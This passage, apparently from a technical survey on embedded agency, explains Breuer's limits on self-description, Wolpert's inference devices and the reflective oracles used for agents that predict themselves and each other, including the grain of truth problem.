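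Breuer also concluded that Alice can't tell from inside whether a quantum measurement collapsed the state, because after she records a qubit that was in the state $|+\rangle$, the partial trace that describes her memory is the same either way. According to *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, the theorem doesn't determine the restricted state, so Breuer had to postulate that it is the partial trace. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* rejects his conclusion, arguing that an observer could examine individual results as well as statistics.

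The theorem rules out Alice having complete knowledge of the whole laboratory, but a decision requires much less than that, and she can still know what she will do next. The states she can't tell apart may differ only in the position of some air molecule, and one bit of her memory may hold a correct prediction of her setting in all of them.

### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) treats observation, prediction and recollection as variants of one activity. Let $u$ be a complete history of the universe. An *inference device* has a setup $X(u)$, such as a typed question, and a conclusion $Y(u)$, which is yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, there is a setup for which the conclusion correctly answers "does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup.

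Every device fails to predict at least one quantity, the opposite of its own conclusion. If the device is asked whether that quantity is "yes", the correct answer is yes exactly when the device answers no, so no setup can make its answer correct. This is the same problem as the red and green box, with the device's own output as the thing to predict.

Two devices also can't both be infallible about each other. If Alice's device answers whether Bob's will conclude "yes", and Bob's answers whether hers will conclude "no", they can't both be right, because her conclusion would have to be both the same as his and the opposite. This contradiction requires both setups to be possible in the same history, so the result depends on the setups being independent, much as Bell's theorem depends on the independence of the measurement settings. Wolpert also defines *strong* inference devices, the counterpart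 of universal Turing machines, and proves that no universe can contain more than one.

These results assume only that the devices belong to the universe they make inferences about. They don't require determinism or a limit on computing power. They rule out infallibility, but they don't show how often a device will be wrong about ordinary matters. A quantity that a device can't infer may even be one that any bystander could read off its display. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows that the same quantity can be arbitrarily complex for one device to infer and close to the minimum complexity for another.

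### Reflective oracles

If two programs each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither finishes. No procedure that programs can consult can always predict them correctly, because a program could use the box's trick of asking for a prediction of its own behavior and doing the opposite. The reflective oracles of the previous section avoid both problems by sometimes answering at random, and *Reflective Oracles* (2015) gives the exact rules.

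A query consists of a program $M$, which may consult the same oracle, and a number $p$. The oracle must answer 1 if $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and 0 if the probability is less than $p$. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Suppose $M$ queries the oracle about whether $M$ will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were more than ½, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so $q$ would be 1 and $1-q$ would be 0, which is a contradiction. A value below ½ leads to a similar contradiction. That leaves $q=\tfrac12$, which the rules permit. Answering at random therefore lets the oracle follow the rules in a case where the box had no correct prediction, and the paper proves that one oracle can satisfy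 the rules for all queries at once.

The same method works for agents that reason about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each show a coin, and Alice wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they don't. Each asks the oracle whether the other will show heads with probability greater than ½, then plays the best response. If Alice were more likely to show heads than tails, Bob would always show tails, so she would too, which contradicts the assumption. The only consistent result is that both show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

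*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses these oracles for agents that learn. An agent has a *grain of truth* if it assigns positive probability to the environment it is in. This is difficult for agents such as AIXI when the environment contains other agents as powerful as they are. The paper constructs a class of environments, some of which contain Bayesian agents whose beliefs range over that same class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does something similar for its embedded Bayesian agents. Its *reflective universal inductor* predicts the history of a universe by mixing hypotheses about universes, and these universes may contain agents that use the inductor.

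With an oracle like this, an agent can have consistent beliefs about a world that includes the agent itself. That doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, because an agent can be consistently certain that it will take the five. It still needs a way to work out what it would have gotten by taking the ten.

It is also unclear where an agent would get the oracle. Programs can approximate some reflective oracles. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), this makes a grain of truth at least distantly plausible for humans. But many oracles satisfy the rules, and the results about games assume that all players use the same one, which is hard to justify for strangers. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, since it can use one oracle for its beliefs about its own choices and about everything else.
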